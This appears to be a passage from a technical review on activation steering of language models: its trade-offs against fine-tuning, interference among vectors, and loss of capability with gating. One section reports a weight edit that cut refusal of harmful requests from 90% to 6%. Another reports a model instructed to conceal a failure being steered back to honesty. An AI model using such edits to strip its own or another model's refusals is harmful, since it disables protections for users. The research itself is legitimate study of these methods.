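The equivalence can also fail because each block adds its output to the residual stream. Let the stream be a single number $x$ and let the block output $F(x)$, which equals $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Adding $F(x)$ to the stream turns an input of 2 into 4 and leaves −2 unchanged. Fine-tuning can change these results to 6 and −2 by doubling $F(x)$. Steering that multiplies the whole stream by one factor cannot, because it would need a factor of 1.5 for the first input and 1 for the second. Conversely, steering can halve both results with a factor of 0.5,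 but rescaling $F(x)$ cannot change the second result because $F(-2)$ is 0. Adila and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear interventions. The difference matters whenever the block does something other than pass its input through.

Trained steering came close to full fine-tuning in tests by Adila and colleagues, who trained a small input-dependent adapter after every block in four models with one to eight billion parameters. They tested each model on six tasks, including reading, common sense and school mathematics. The adapters had at most 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the model, and their average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. Constant vectors trailed full fine-tuning by an average of 1.7 to 4.7 points. On ListOps, a task with long nested lists, Qwen3-4B scored 77.1% after full fine-tuning, 74.0% with the adapters and 65.3%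 with constant vectors.

These scores show that steering can teach a model nearly as much as fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues tested the models only on the tasks they had trained them for, so the scores don't establish whether the two methods have equal side effects. But an intervention strong enough to replace fine-tuning is probably strong enough to disturb other abilities.

### What "temporary" adds

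Removing an activation-level intervention restores the original model exactly, but a weight edit is also reversible if someone keeps the old weights or the update. ROME's update is the product of two vectors, so storing 8,000 numbers is enough to undo it in GPT-2 XL. Undoing one edit in a long series is harder. If someone subtracts the fortieth of a hundred ROME edits, the sixty later edits remain, and ROME calculated those for a model that included the fortieth.

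A temporary intervention can still affect a conversation after the intervention is removed, because text the model generated under steering remains part of its input. A new conversation doesn't contain that text, so the effect doesn't carry over.

Corrections do not build up if the system computes each one afresh and then discards it, as LLM-CAS does. A system can also use a gate to intervene only on some inputs. When the gate stays closed, the model computes exactly what it would have without the intervention. Software can likewise switch a weight change, such as a LoRA adapter, on for one request and off for the next. The protection therefore comes from applying the change conditionally, and intervening on activations mainly reduces the computing resources needed to do so.

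### When many vectors are active together

Suppose a company stores one vector for each error it has found and keeps them all on because it doesn't know which question will come next. Removing all the vectors still restores the original model, and removing one leaves exactly the sum of the others. But the corrections accumulate, and every input receives their sum, which is a single large change to the bias.

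The length of the vectors' sum depends on how closely they point in the same direction. The cosine between two vectors measures this, and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. A hundred vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, add up to a vector of length 10. If every pair has a cosine of 0.1 instead, the sum has a length of about 33.

Real steering vectors can overlap much more. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If all four have equal length and strength, adding the concise and expert vectors together shifts activations only 55% as far as intended along each one, while adding the casual and empathetic vectors shifts them 146% as far.

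In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) measured such interference in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, using vectors for writing styles such as rhetorical questions or a formal tone. They tuned each vector separately, then combined the vectors in several ways. With two vectors active, the average score for expressing the styles fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method. With four, most methods no longer produced the styles at all.

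When Subbiah and colleagues applied two vectors at their separately tuned strengths, each at its own layer, coherence was only 41 out of 100 for Qwen and 48 for Llama. When they scaled the vectors to equal length and averaged them, coherence stayed between 76 and 97, but averaging gave each vector only half its weight. Adding vectors at full strength therefore risks making the text incoherent, while limiting their total weight weakens each correction. These experiments concern style, so they don't show how a hundred factual corrections would interact.

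Results conflict on whether spreading steering vectors across layers helps. *SYNC* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which vectors interfered less with one another when placed at separate layers, but Subbiah and colleagues found that this placement often produced incoherent text. Ostermann and colleagues rate the evidence on combining steering methods as mixed.

Keeping old corrections unchanged does not stop a new one from interfering with them, because the new one adds its own output to theirs. *SPACE-LoRA* (2026) likewise points out that a new adapter can still change the model's answers on earlier tasks when all earlier adapters are frozen.

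*Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RILKE, a system that stores many interventions but activates at most one per question, so their effects do not add up. RILKE compares the model's activations for a question with those it stored for each corrected question. It applies the intervention with the closest match, or none if that match is too weak. Because RILKE reads these activations before any intervention acts, adding a correction does not change how it recognizes older ones. Storing more interventions takes more memory, so RILKE can let similar facts share one, which brings back some risk that those facts will interfere with each other.

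### Making a temporary change permanent

An intervention loses most of these advantages once someone writes it into the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this with five models of 3 to 14 billion weights and then trained them further. Instead of adding a constant vector, they weakened or strengthened whatever part of an activation already lay along a chosen direction $d$. Removing that part completely gives

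$$h' = h - d\,(d^{\top}h)$$

Removing the component of $h = (1, 2)$ along $d = (1, 0)$ gives $(0, 2)$. Replacing each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W - d\,d^{\top}W$ has the same effect. Adding a constant vector requires a bias, because a matrix always maps an input of zeros to an output of zeros.

One edit made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and another made their brief answers shorter. Glass and colleagues then trained each edited model either on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning with a reward model that scored its answers. The table gives averages over the five models.

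| Measure | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Supervised fine-tuning restored much of the refusal behaviour, even though only about 0.1% of its examples contained refusals. The same training barely changed refusal in unedited models, so it had counteracted the edit's effect. Yet it reversed less than 1% of the edit's change to the weights. The models seem to refuse through a different mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. The two training methods used different data, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning preserves the edit's effect better.

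Models also differed widely. The three Llama models kept their shorter answers after supervised fine-tuning, but the answers from SOLAR, a model with 10.7 billion weights, went from 72 tokens back to 128, about their original length.

Here the model partly lost the correction itself. Subtracting the edit afterwards would not restore the original model either, because fine-tuning changed the other weights. Glass and colleagues recommend steering during inference where possible, since developers can then compute a new vector after each round of training. They did not measure general capability. When someone first writes an intervention into the weights, however, it reduces general capability by exactly as much as it would if it were always switched on.

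### Forgetting in the controller

A system can keep its language model frozen and still forget if it continues to train the part that produces or chooses the interventions. In *CRAFT*, Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026) teach a frozen model a series of tasks by learning interventions on its residual stream. They warn that tasks sharing an intervention can still interfere with one another, and they avoid using a learned gate to assign new tasks because its parameters "can themselves forget".

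CRAFT gives dissimilar tasks separate interventions and reserves a small part for each task that no other task uses. When tasks share an intervention, a penalty discourages new training from changing the model's outputs too much. CRAFT uses simple classifiers to recognize tasks at test time, and whenever a task is added, it refits them from scratch on stored examples of every task. Hossen and colleagues report that CRAFT reduces forgetting compared with LoRA-based methods but doesn't eliminate it.

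They also prove a limit on how much an old task can suffer. Let $D$ be the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of complete answers have moved, on the old task's own prompts. If answers get scores from 0 to 1, the average score cannot change by more than

$$\sqrt{D/2}$$

A divergence of 0.02 thus limits the change to ten percentage points. However, CRAFT's training penalty measures divergence on the new task's prompts, and Hossen and colleagues say that it does not guarantee a small divergence on the old ones. Similarly, good behaviour on new errors does not prove that any controller still handles the old ones.

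*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) explains why computing each change afresh does not remove the problem of forgetting. It discusses hypernetworks, which generate another network's weights for each task. They can avoid forgetting because no single set of generated weights has to serve every task. But the knowledge is now stored in the hypernetwork, which learned all its tasks together. Training it on one task after another would remove that protection.

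LLM-CAS learns its choices through reinforcement learning, where forgetting is also a known problem. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) lists it as unsolved and traces it partly to shared weights. In a robotics study, *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), a learned policy that edited a robot controller's activations worked better than fine-tuning the controller's weights, which was unstable. This is an encouraging parallel, but the comparison used one new objective, so it did not test whether the editing policy would forget that objective while learning another.

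No published experiment appears to train an LLM-CAS agent on one set of errors and then on a different set, so the idea that its controller forgets is only an inference from its design. In the earlier invented example, a learned mask value of 0.9 gave a factor of 1.45. If training on new errors reduced that value to 0.2, the factor for the old error would fall to 1.10, which may be too small to correct it.

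PPO offers limited protection because it compares each update with the policy just before it. If ten successive updates each multiplied the probability of a useful choice by 0.8, it would fall from 60% to about 6%.

If a controller forgets earlier corrections, old errors may return while it is switched on, or it may apply perturbations that create new ones. Developers could freeze the controller after its first training, but then it would not learn from errors they found later. Retraining it on old and new errors together should reduce the risk, provided developers keep the old cases and retest them each time.

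## What an intervention costs while it is switched on

The main drawback of an activation-level intervention is active loss, the drop in general capability while the intervention is switched on. There is usually some loss because a model uses the same activations for every task. For example, a vector that makes answers more truthful also shifts the activations that later layers use for arithmetic or grammar. The size of the loss depends on how strong the intervention is, which tokens it changes, and perhaps whether it acts on a whole layer or on single neurons.

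### Why weak steering is cheap

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.8 and two wrong answers 0.1 each. There is no reason to expect steering for an unrelated purpose to favour any of them. Say it raises one wrong answer's score by $x$ and lowers the other's by $x$. Models turn scores into probabilities with exponentials, so the combined weight of the wrong answers changes from 0.2 to $0.1(e^{x} + e^{-x})$. The right answer's probability falls to 0.78 at $x = 0.5$, 0.72 at $x = 1$ and 0.52 at $x = 2$. Doubling $x$ from 0.5 to 1 roughly quadruples the loss, from 2 percentage points to 8, because for small $x$ the rise in one wrong answer's weight nearly cancels the fall in the other's, and the remainder grows roughly in proportion to $x^2$.

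Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, develop this idea into two theorems. They add vectors of the same length $r$ at a range of layers. The first theorem covers the behaviour they want to change. An answer scores +1 if it shows the wanted behaviour and −1 if it doesn't, and $B_0$ is the average score without steering. With steering, the average is at least

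$$\tanh(c\,r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0)$$

where $c$ depends on the model and the vector. If $B_0 = -0.5$ and $c = 0.5$, this minimum rises to −0.05 at $r = 1$ and 0.42 at $r = 2$, so each unit of strength adds about the same amount. It then levels off, reaching 0.74 at $r = 3$ and 0.96 at $r = 5$.

The second theorem covers helpfulness, which they define as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. If that probability is $P_0$ without steering, then with steering it is at most

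$$\frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,k\,\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2r^2\big)}$$

Here $k$ is a constant below 1 and $s$ measures how strongly the vector disturbs the answers. Because the strength $r$ is squared, the decline is slow at first and then faster.

The theorems need three assumptions. First, doubling $r$ must double the change in the last layer, which Wolf and colleagues found to hold for small $r$. Second, the change must separate every wanted answer from every unwanted one by a clear margin. They checked this only on average, by measuring the distance between the centres of the two groups. Third, on unrelated questions the change must act like random noise on the most likely answers. In two 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, the noise on the ten likeliest tokens looked random, and its spread grew in proportion to $r$.

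The last assumption is the doubtful one for factual corrections. A vector that improves answers to trivia questions is related to what a general-knowledge test measures, so it could push many of the test answers in the same direction. The loss would then be linear at first, or the vector might even improve the score.

The second theorem gives only an upper limit on how much helpfulness can survive steering, so it can't guarantee that weak steering does little harm. It also doesn't prove that weak steering does any harm, because the limit starts above the model's actual score. With the most favourable constants that Wolf and colleagues report, the limit drops below $P_0$ only once $r$ reaches a value somewhere between 2.4 and 4.7.

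The experiments give better evidence that weak steering does little harm to general capability. They used vectors for harmful and racist behaviour to steer an unaligned model away from each behaviour and a chat model towards it. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the average behaviour in every case. With the same vectors, the probability of correct answers in three MMLU subjects followed a curve like the predicted one and had not fallen far at 2.5. Scores on a set of programming problems also peaked near zero strength.

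To illustrate the two curves with invented numbers, suppose a correction of strength $r$ gains $10r$ points and loses $2r^2$ points elsewhere. At $r = 1$ it gains 10 points and loses 2. The net gain is largest at $r = 2.5$, where the correction gains 25 points and loses 12.5. At $r = 5$ it gains and loses 50 points, and at any higher strength it loses more than it gains.

That calculation assumes the benefit and the harm apply to equally many inputs. If the vector acts on every input but only one in ten needs the correction, the average benefit is $r$ while the average harm is still $2r^2$. The break-even value of $r$ then drops from 5 to 0.5.

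Wolf and colleagues expect fine-tuning to preserve helpfulness better than steering, because fine-tuning takes many small steps that serve several behaviours together, while steering takes one large step for a single behaviour and adds noise to the others. This contradicts the usual assumption that temporary changes are gentler, but they leave the question for future work.

### Preference and usable text

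A steered model can fail in two ways. It may show too little of the wanted behaviour, or it may stop writing usable text. Xu and colleagues measure the two separately by giving the model a question with two prepared answers. For a restaurant review, $A_p$ might praise the food and $A_n$ might complain about it. They define

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)} \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P(A_p)+P(A_n)}{1-P(A_p)-P(A_n)}$$

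Preference compares the two answers with each other, while utility compares both of them with everything else the model might write. If steering raises $P(A_p)$ from 0.1 to 0.15 and lowers $P(A_n)$ from 0.3 to 0.05, preference rises from −1.1 to 1.1. Utility falls from −0.4 to −1.4, because the two sensible answers now share a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.4. (Real probabilities for whole answers are far smaller.) The missing probability may have gone to nonsense or to a third review that is just as good, so a fall in utility is a warning sign but can't replace a benchmark score.

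Xu and colleagues plotted preference and utility against intervention strength for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using concepts such as power-seeking. Preference rose in a nearly straight line at low strengths, then bent and flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength, stayed close to its peak over a narrow range, and declined in both directions outside that range before settling at a lower level.

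They explain the decline by the region of activation space that a model normally uses. Training has only prepared the later layers for activations in or near this region, so a large shift produces activations that those layers decode badly. A factor $D$ describes how well decoding still works at strength $m$. For positive strengths it is

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m-m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}$$

where $m_+$ is the point at which decoding works best, and $L_+$ and $p_+$ set how quickly it gets worse. With $m_+ = 0$, $L_+ = 25$ and $p_+ = 1$, the factor is 0.96 at a strength of 1, 0.5 at 5 and 0.2 at 10. Utility depends on $D$ alone. Preference is roughly $m$ times $D$, so it rises with strength until poor decoding outweighs the push.

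Xu and colleagues measured the curves, but they assumed that the normal region exists, that decoding worsens outside it in a particular way, and that this worsening causes most of the loss. Their formulas fit the curves closely, with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most cases. But the utility formula has up to eight adjustable parameters, counting the separate set for negative strengths, and a formula that flexible can fit most smooth curves with a single hump. The fits also use strength as a proxy for distance from the normal region. Random interference of the kind Wolf and colleagues describe could produce a similar decline even if the activations never left that region. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing equally large shifts that end at different distances from the region.

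Under both accounts, the loss at first grows with the square of the strength. This shared prediction is weak evidence for either account, because any smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its peak. It also doesn't determine how wide the safe range of strengths is, so researchers have to measure that range for each vector.

The way a vector is learned can widen that range. Xu and colleagues trained vectors to favour $A_p$ over $A_n$ while keeping both answers likely. They had another model grade Gemma's answers on the wanted concept, instruction-following and fluency, and combined the three grades into a score from 0 to 2. These vectors scored 1.65, compared with 1.45 for vectors from ordinary fine-tuning and 1.06 for a simple difference of average activations. Like the reward in LLM-CAS, this training protects the quality of the steered answers but includes no unrelated tasks.

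### Benchmark scores under steering

*Painless Activation Steering* reports the widest test of how a steering method affects general knowledge. The method builds vectors from a model's own right and wrong answers, much as LLM-CAS learns from bad cases, and adds them at every token the model produces. The paper tests vectors for 15 behaviours, including ten kinds of social bias, on three models with seven or eight billion weights. For each behaviour, it selects the layer and strength that worked best, then measures how the vector changes accuracy on all 57 MMLU subjects.

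Most vectors changed MMLU scores by three points or less, but those against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) lowered scores by 21 points on average, and those for TruthfulQA by 13. Vectors for a test of moral duties also lowered scores by as much as 11 points in two of the models.

The table shows results for four of the behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three ways of building the vector. Each cell gives the change on the behaviour and then the change on MMLU, both in percentage points.

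| Behaviour | From all the model's answers | From its wrong answers only | From whole questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias by race and gender | +17 / +1 | +20 / 0 | +11 / −3 |
| Moral duties | +4 / −8 | +5 / −11 | +1 / 0 |
| TruthfulQA | +13 / −6 | +16 / −10 | +27 / −16 |
| Sycophancy | +43 / −31 | +33 / −38 | +43 / −17 |

A larger benefit doesn't always come with a larger loss of capability. Two of the sycophancy vectors produced gains of 43 points each, but one lowered the MMLU score by 31 points and the other by 17. The third produced the smallest gain and the largest MMLU loss. An unsteered Llama-3.1-8B without chat training scores about 64% on MMLU, so a loss of 38 points would leave a similar model close to the 25% expected from guessing.

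High strengths caused much of the damage. The search allowed strengths up to 32 and scored them only on the target behaviour, so it did not penalise damage to other abilities. The selected strengths reached 32 for sycophancy and 8 for TruthfulQA. Capping the search at 5 reduced the average MMLU loss for these two behaviours to 9%, which is still serious for a correction that stays on all the time. *Painless Activation Steering* recommends a strength of about 1 and advises users to switch the vector off whenever the model is doing something else.

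Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, report milder side effects from rotating activations instead of adding to them. They rotate within a fixed plane containing the direction they want to control, in this case refusal of harmful requests. Suppose the activation is $(3, 4, 12)$ and the plane is the first two coordinates. The part in the plane, $(3, 4)$, has length 5, so rotating it onto the first axis gives $(5, 0, 12)$. The third coordinate and the total length of 13 stay the same. Adding $(10, 0, 0)$ instead would give $(13, 4, 12)$, whose length is about 18.

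Vu and Nguyen rotated the activations of six models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, to 36 angles. At each angle they ran shortened versions of six benchmarks, including MMLU and a school mathematics test. Scores mostly stayed near their unsteered level and sometimes rose above it, except for Qwen2.5-3B, which scored lower on all the benchmarks at about a third of the angles. Each shortened benchmark has 100 questions, so losses of two or three points would be hard to detect.

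The benchmark scores also come from an adaptive version, which turns an activation only if it already points towards refusal. Vu and Nguyen found that activations for harmless requests tend to point the other way. Benchmark questions are mostly harmless, so the method may have left many of their activations unchanged. When Vu and Nguyen turned every activation, models with at least seven billion weights still wrote coherent text, but the two smaller models often didn't. Qwen2.5-3B inserted refusals in Chinese into answers to English prompts. The good scores are therefore better evidence for selective steering than for steering that is always on.

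### Steering every token or only one

An intervention can also act on fewer tokens. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare steering at every token with steering only at the last token of the prompt. The prompt contains a document that contradicts something the model learned in training, and steering is meant to make the model follow the document.

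The earlier method SPARE and the newer KPI both steer with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one input. Each feature has a direction that works like a steering vector. SPARE changes many features across four to six layers. KPI first changes each candidate feature alone and records which others become more active. It then keeps the 8 to 15 features that became more active when many of the others were changed and that also work well by themselves.

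The table gives scores in percent with the settings that Zhang and colleagues chose for one of their two datasets.

| Test | Model | Unsteered | SPARE, last token | SPARE, every token | KPI, last token | KPI, every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3-8B | 64.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4 | 64.3 | 30.1 | 64.2 | 62.5 |
| MMLU | Gemma-2-9B | 69.6 | 68.9 | 23.0 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
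| School mathematics | Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 33.1 | – | 35.7 | – |
| School mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 37.8 | – | 37.8 | – |
| School mathematics | Gemma-2-9B | 62.6 | 53.0 | – | 61.0 | – |

When SPARE was applied at every token, all three models scored at or near chance on MMLU and produced fragments of web addresses instead of answers. Applying it with the same settings only at the last prompt token left MMLU scores almost unchanged. However, Zhang and colleagues had tuned the strengths for that one token, and they may be far too high for use at every token. The drop in scores therefore shows that settings tuned for the last token don't carry over to every token, but a weaker version of SPARE might have preserved MMLU scores even at every token.

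Intervening on only one token still reduced performance in mathematics. With SPARE, Gemma's mathematics score fell by almost ten points, while its MMLU score fell by less than one. A likely reason is that an MMLU answer is a single letter, whereas a mathematics problem needs a chain of steps, each of which can draw on the altered token or on an earlier mistake. A test with one-letter answers can miss this damage completely.

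Steering also made some answers wrong on the task it was meant to improve. On questions where the document agreed with what the models had learned, unsteered accuracy was at least 99%. SPARE lowered it to between 77% and 95%, depending on the model and dataset, and KPI to between 95% and 99%. The KPI figures may slightly understate the harm, because Zhang and colleagues sometimes chose a less effective steering strength that did better on side-effect checks. KPI still made the models follow the document more often than SPARE did in every comparison, while changing far fewer features. The extra features that SPARE changed seem to have added disruption without much correction.

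### Whether single neurons are more selective

KPI's success with a few features suggests going further and changing only a few neurons, as LLM-CAS tries to do. Compared with a steering vector, a neuron has a built-in advantage. If its activation is $a$ and its output vector is $w$, scaling the activation by a factor $g$ changes the layer's output by

$$(g-1)\,a\,w$$

If the neuron is inactive, $a$ is zero and so is the change. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

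The advantage depends on the type of perturbation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on the question that needs correcting and 0 on an unrelated one. Doubling its activation adds $2w$ to the output on the first question and nothing on the second. Setting it to 4 on every input also adds $2w$ on the first, but adds $4w$ on the second. Random noise also changes the output on inputs where the neuron would have been inactive. LLM-CAS can choose noise as well as scaling, so only some of its perturbations leave inactive neurons unchanged.

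Selectivity also depends on what activates a neuron. For years, most researchers thought neurons mix unrelated concepts because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the model's last layer seemed full of such mixtures. Cammarata attributes the confusion mainly to flaws in that model's design and to weak tools for studying it. In a better-designed model of the same size, trained on the same data, at least 99% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

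The essay estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides technical support for it, though Cammarata co-wrote that paper. A separate team, Shone and Dunlap (2026), reported a similar result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

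A neuron with one main job can still serve several tasks, however. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" to the model's output, both for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron never has to handle both topics in one input, but weakening it to correct an answer about the program could also damage the answer about the Gospel.

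Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a correction may be easy to understand but still affect many other things. A neuron for a common name or a country probably contributes to thousands of facts.

Model size may change how often such overlaps occur. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, keeping only the most active 8% of neurons on each token in selected feed-forward blocks of a large Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. If a correction changed 100 neurons at random, an unrelated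 token would need about 38 of them in the smallest model and 22 in the largest. An actual correction would not change neurons at random, and those that serve common words and names would overlap more.

The TruthfulQA results for Llama-2-7B-Chat allow a rough comparison of side effects. LLM-CAS and the neuron version of SADI made more answers truthful than CAA's single vector did, and they reduced informativeness by well under half as much. The version of SADI that acts on attention heads reduced it even less. All three methods adapt their changes to the input, which may explain the smaller losses more than the choice of neurons does.

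## Intervening only on the inputs that need correction

The largest losses under steering came from interventions that acted on every input. A gate limits the loss by applying the intervention only where an input seems to need it. The average loss on ordinary inputs is then

$$\text{average loss} = f \times d$$

where $f$ is the share of ordinary inputs on which the gate fires and $d$ is the mean loss on those inputs. If the gate fires on 2% of ordinary questions and the intervention costs 10 points there, the average loss is 0.2 points, which most benchmarks could not detect.

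*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows how much general capability a model can preserve when the intervention is applied selectively. It tests strengthening a feature that makes a model refuse harmful requests, either on every prompt or only on prompts classified as unsafe. The table gives the results in percent.

| Setup | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | School mathematics |
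|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Always on | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Only on flagged prompts | 85.9 | 9.1 | 66.2 | 84.7 |

The gate kept nearly three quarters of the gain in refusals and reduced the MMLU loss from 33 points to under 3. If steering was as harmful on the flagged MMLU questions as on the average MMLU question, the classifier flagged about 8% of the benchmark. This estimate is rough because the inputs that trigger a gate may not be typical. For example, a gate that detects doubtful facts will mostly trigger on hard factual questions, where an intervention may do more harm than usual.

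### Checking every token

Some gates check the prompt once, while others check each token separately. A token-level gate can catch an error that begins halfway through an answer, but it also has many more chances to fire by mistake. Suppose it fires needlessly on 0.1% of tokens, independently each time. The chance of at least one needless intervention in a 500-token answer is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

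so the gate affects about 39% of answers. To bring that down to 2%, the rate per token would have to fall to about 0.004%, or one token in 25,000.

In practice, false triggers probably cluster, because an unusual name or a quotation can set off several in a row. Clustering would affect fewer answers but put more interventions in each of them. Changing one token usually does less harm than changing all 500, though it can still lower mathematics scores.

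### Estimating whether an answer is wrong

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, designed a gate called MERA specifically for wrong answers. They ran a model on questions with known answers and recorded its activations and its error, defined as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer. At each layer they then trained a linear probe, a list of numbers $w$ for which $w^{\top}h$ estimates the error from the activation $h$. MERA adds the smallest vector that brings this estimate down to a threshold $\alpha$:

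$$v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w^{\top}h \le \alpha \\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha - w^{\top}h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w & \text{if } w^{\top}h > \alpha \end{cases}$$

Take $w = (0.3, 0.4)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The activation $(1, 1)$ has an estimated error of 0.7, so MERA adds $(-0.24, -0.32)$, which lowers the estimate to exactly 0.5. An activation with an estimate of 0.9 gets twice the push, and one with an estimate of 0.4 gets none. (A shorthand version of the rule in the paper has a maximum where it needs a minimum, and would steer only the answers that already look right.)

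To choose $\alpha$, Hedström and colleagues try ten values on a separate set of questions. They accept a value only if it raises accuracy by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $K$ is the number of values tried, $N$ is the number of questions and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of being fooled by chance. With ten values, 500 questions and a risk of 1%, the gain has to exceed 8.7 percentage points. If no value passes, MERA abstains, which here means that it leaves the model alone for the entire task.

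The tests covered six models with one to three billion weights on five tasks, with two ways of reading each answer. Of the 60 comparisons, accuracy rose in 24, did not measurably change in 34 and fell slightly in two. On spam detection, MERA closed 87% of the gap between one Llama model's accuracy and a perfect score, but on questions from MMLU, accuracy rose in only three of 24 comparisons. One ungated baseline reduced accuracy to zero on several tasks. The same steering direction did no harm with MERA's threshold, mainly because the calibration usually ruled it out.

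MERA's statistical guarantee covers average accuracy on questions like those used for calibration, so some right answers can become wrong as long as more wrong ones become right. The guarantee also assumes that the task is known, whereas a chat assistant receives a mixture of tasks. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that MERA may impair general capabilities and leave the question to later work. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) adds that the MERA experiments did not test open-ended writing or measure whether the steered text remained plausible.

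*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) provides a partial test by using MERA to reduce toxic text while tracking MMLU scores. MERA gave a better trade-off between toxicity and MMLU than ITI at a fixed strength. In most settings, MERA did worse than the paper's own method, which scales the strength to the input, and the gap was widest on two Qwen models.

### A threshold along one direction

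A gate can also measure where an activation lies along the steering direction itself. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested two such gates in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to conceal a failure or to be dismissive towards people in distress, then tried to restore its honesty or compassion by steering.

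For honesty, they trained a linear classifier on the model's activations during honest and dishonest answers to 50 scenarios. The classifier supplies a direction $\hat v$ of length 1 and a boundary $m$ between the two groups. For each token, the gate computes the projection $\rho = h^{\top}\hat v$, the token's position along that direction. If $\rho$ is at or above $m$, the token stays as it is. Below the boundary, Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) uses

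$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v$$

and Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) uses

$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho)\,\hat v$$

StTP moves every flagged token to the same target $s$, however close the token is to the boundary. StMP moves each flagged token in proportion to its distance from the boundary. Suppose $m = 0$, $s = 10$ and $\alpha = 4$. A token at −1 moves to 10 under StTP and to 7 under StMP. A token at −0.1, barely on the wrong side, moves to 10 under StTP and to 0.7 under StMP.

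The table compares both methods with a fixed vector added at every token. A judge model scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100, and MMLU scores are percentages.

| Setup | Honesty | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU under compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instructions, no steering | 93 | 82.2 | 81 | 82.2 |
| Bad instructions, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Fixed vector | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
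| StTP | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

StMP stayed within about three points of the unsteered MMLU score, while StTP lost 16 points under honesty steering, more than the fixed vector did. Herbster and colleagues traced the loss to how StTP handles neutral text. On Llama, tokens from ordinary benchmark questions fall near or below the honesty boundary, so StTP treats many of them as dishonest and moves them toward a target 36 standard deviations beyond the average for honest answers. A gate that fires on most ordinary tokens gives little protection, and with a large enough push it can do more harm than steering without a gate.

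The classifier was trained only to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, so its training did not determine which side of the boundary neutral text would fall on. The problem did not appear on Qwen3.6-27B, where StTP's MMLU score under honesty steering stayed within about 0.6 points of the unsteered model's. Developers would therefore have to check the boundary against neutral text for each model. Lowering it would leave more neutral tokens unchanged, but it would also leave more dishonest ones uncorrected.

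StMP's advantage may come partly from correcting less, since it had the lowest honesty and compassion scores of the three methods. A toxicity test gives stronger evidence for both gates, StTP and StMP. When the fixed vector was strong enough to restore polite answers, a judge preferred the steered model's replies on a general instruction-following benchmark only 6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. StTP and StMP restored nearly as much politeness, and the judge preferred their replies between 44% and 53% of the time at every strength tested.

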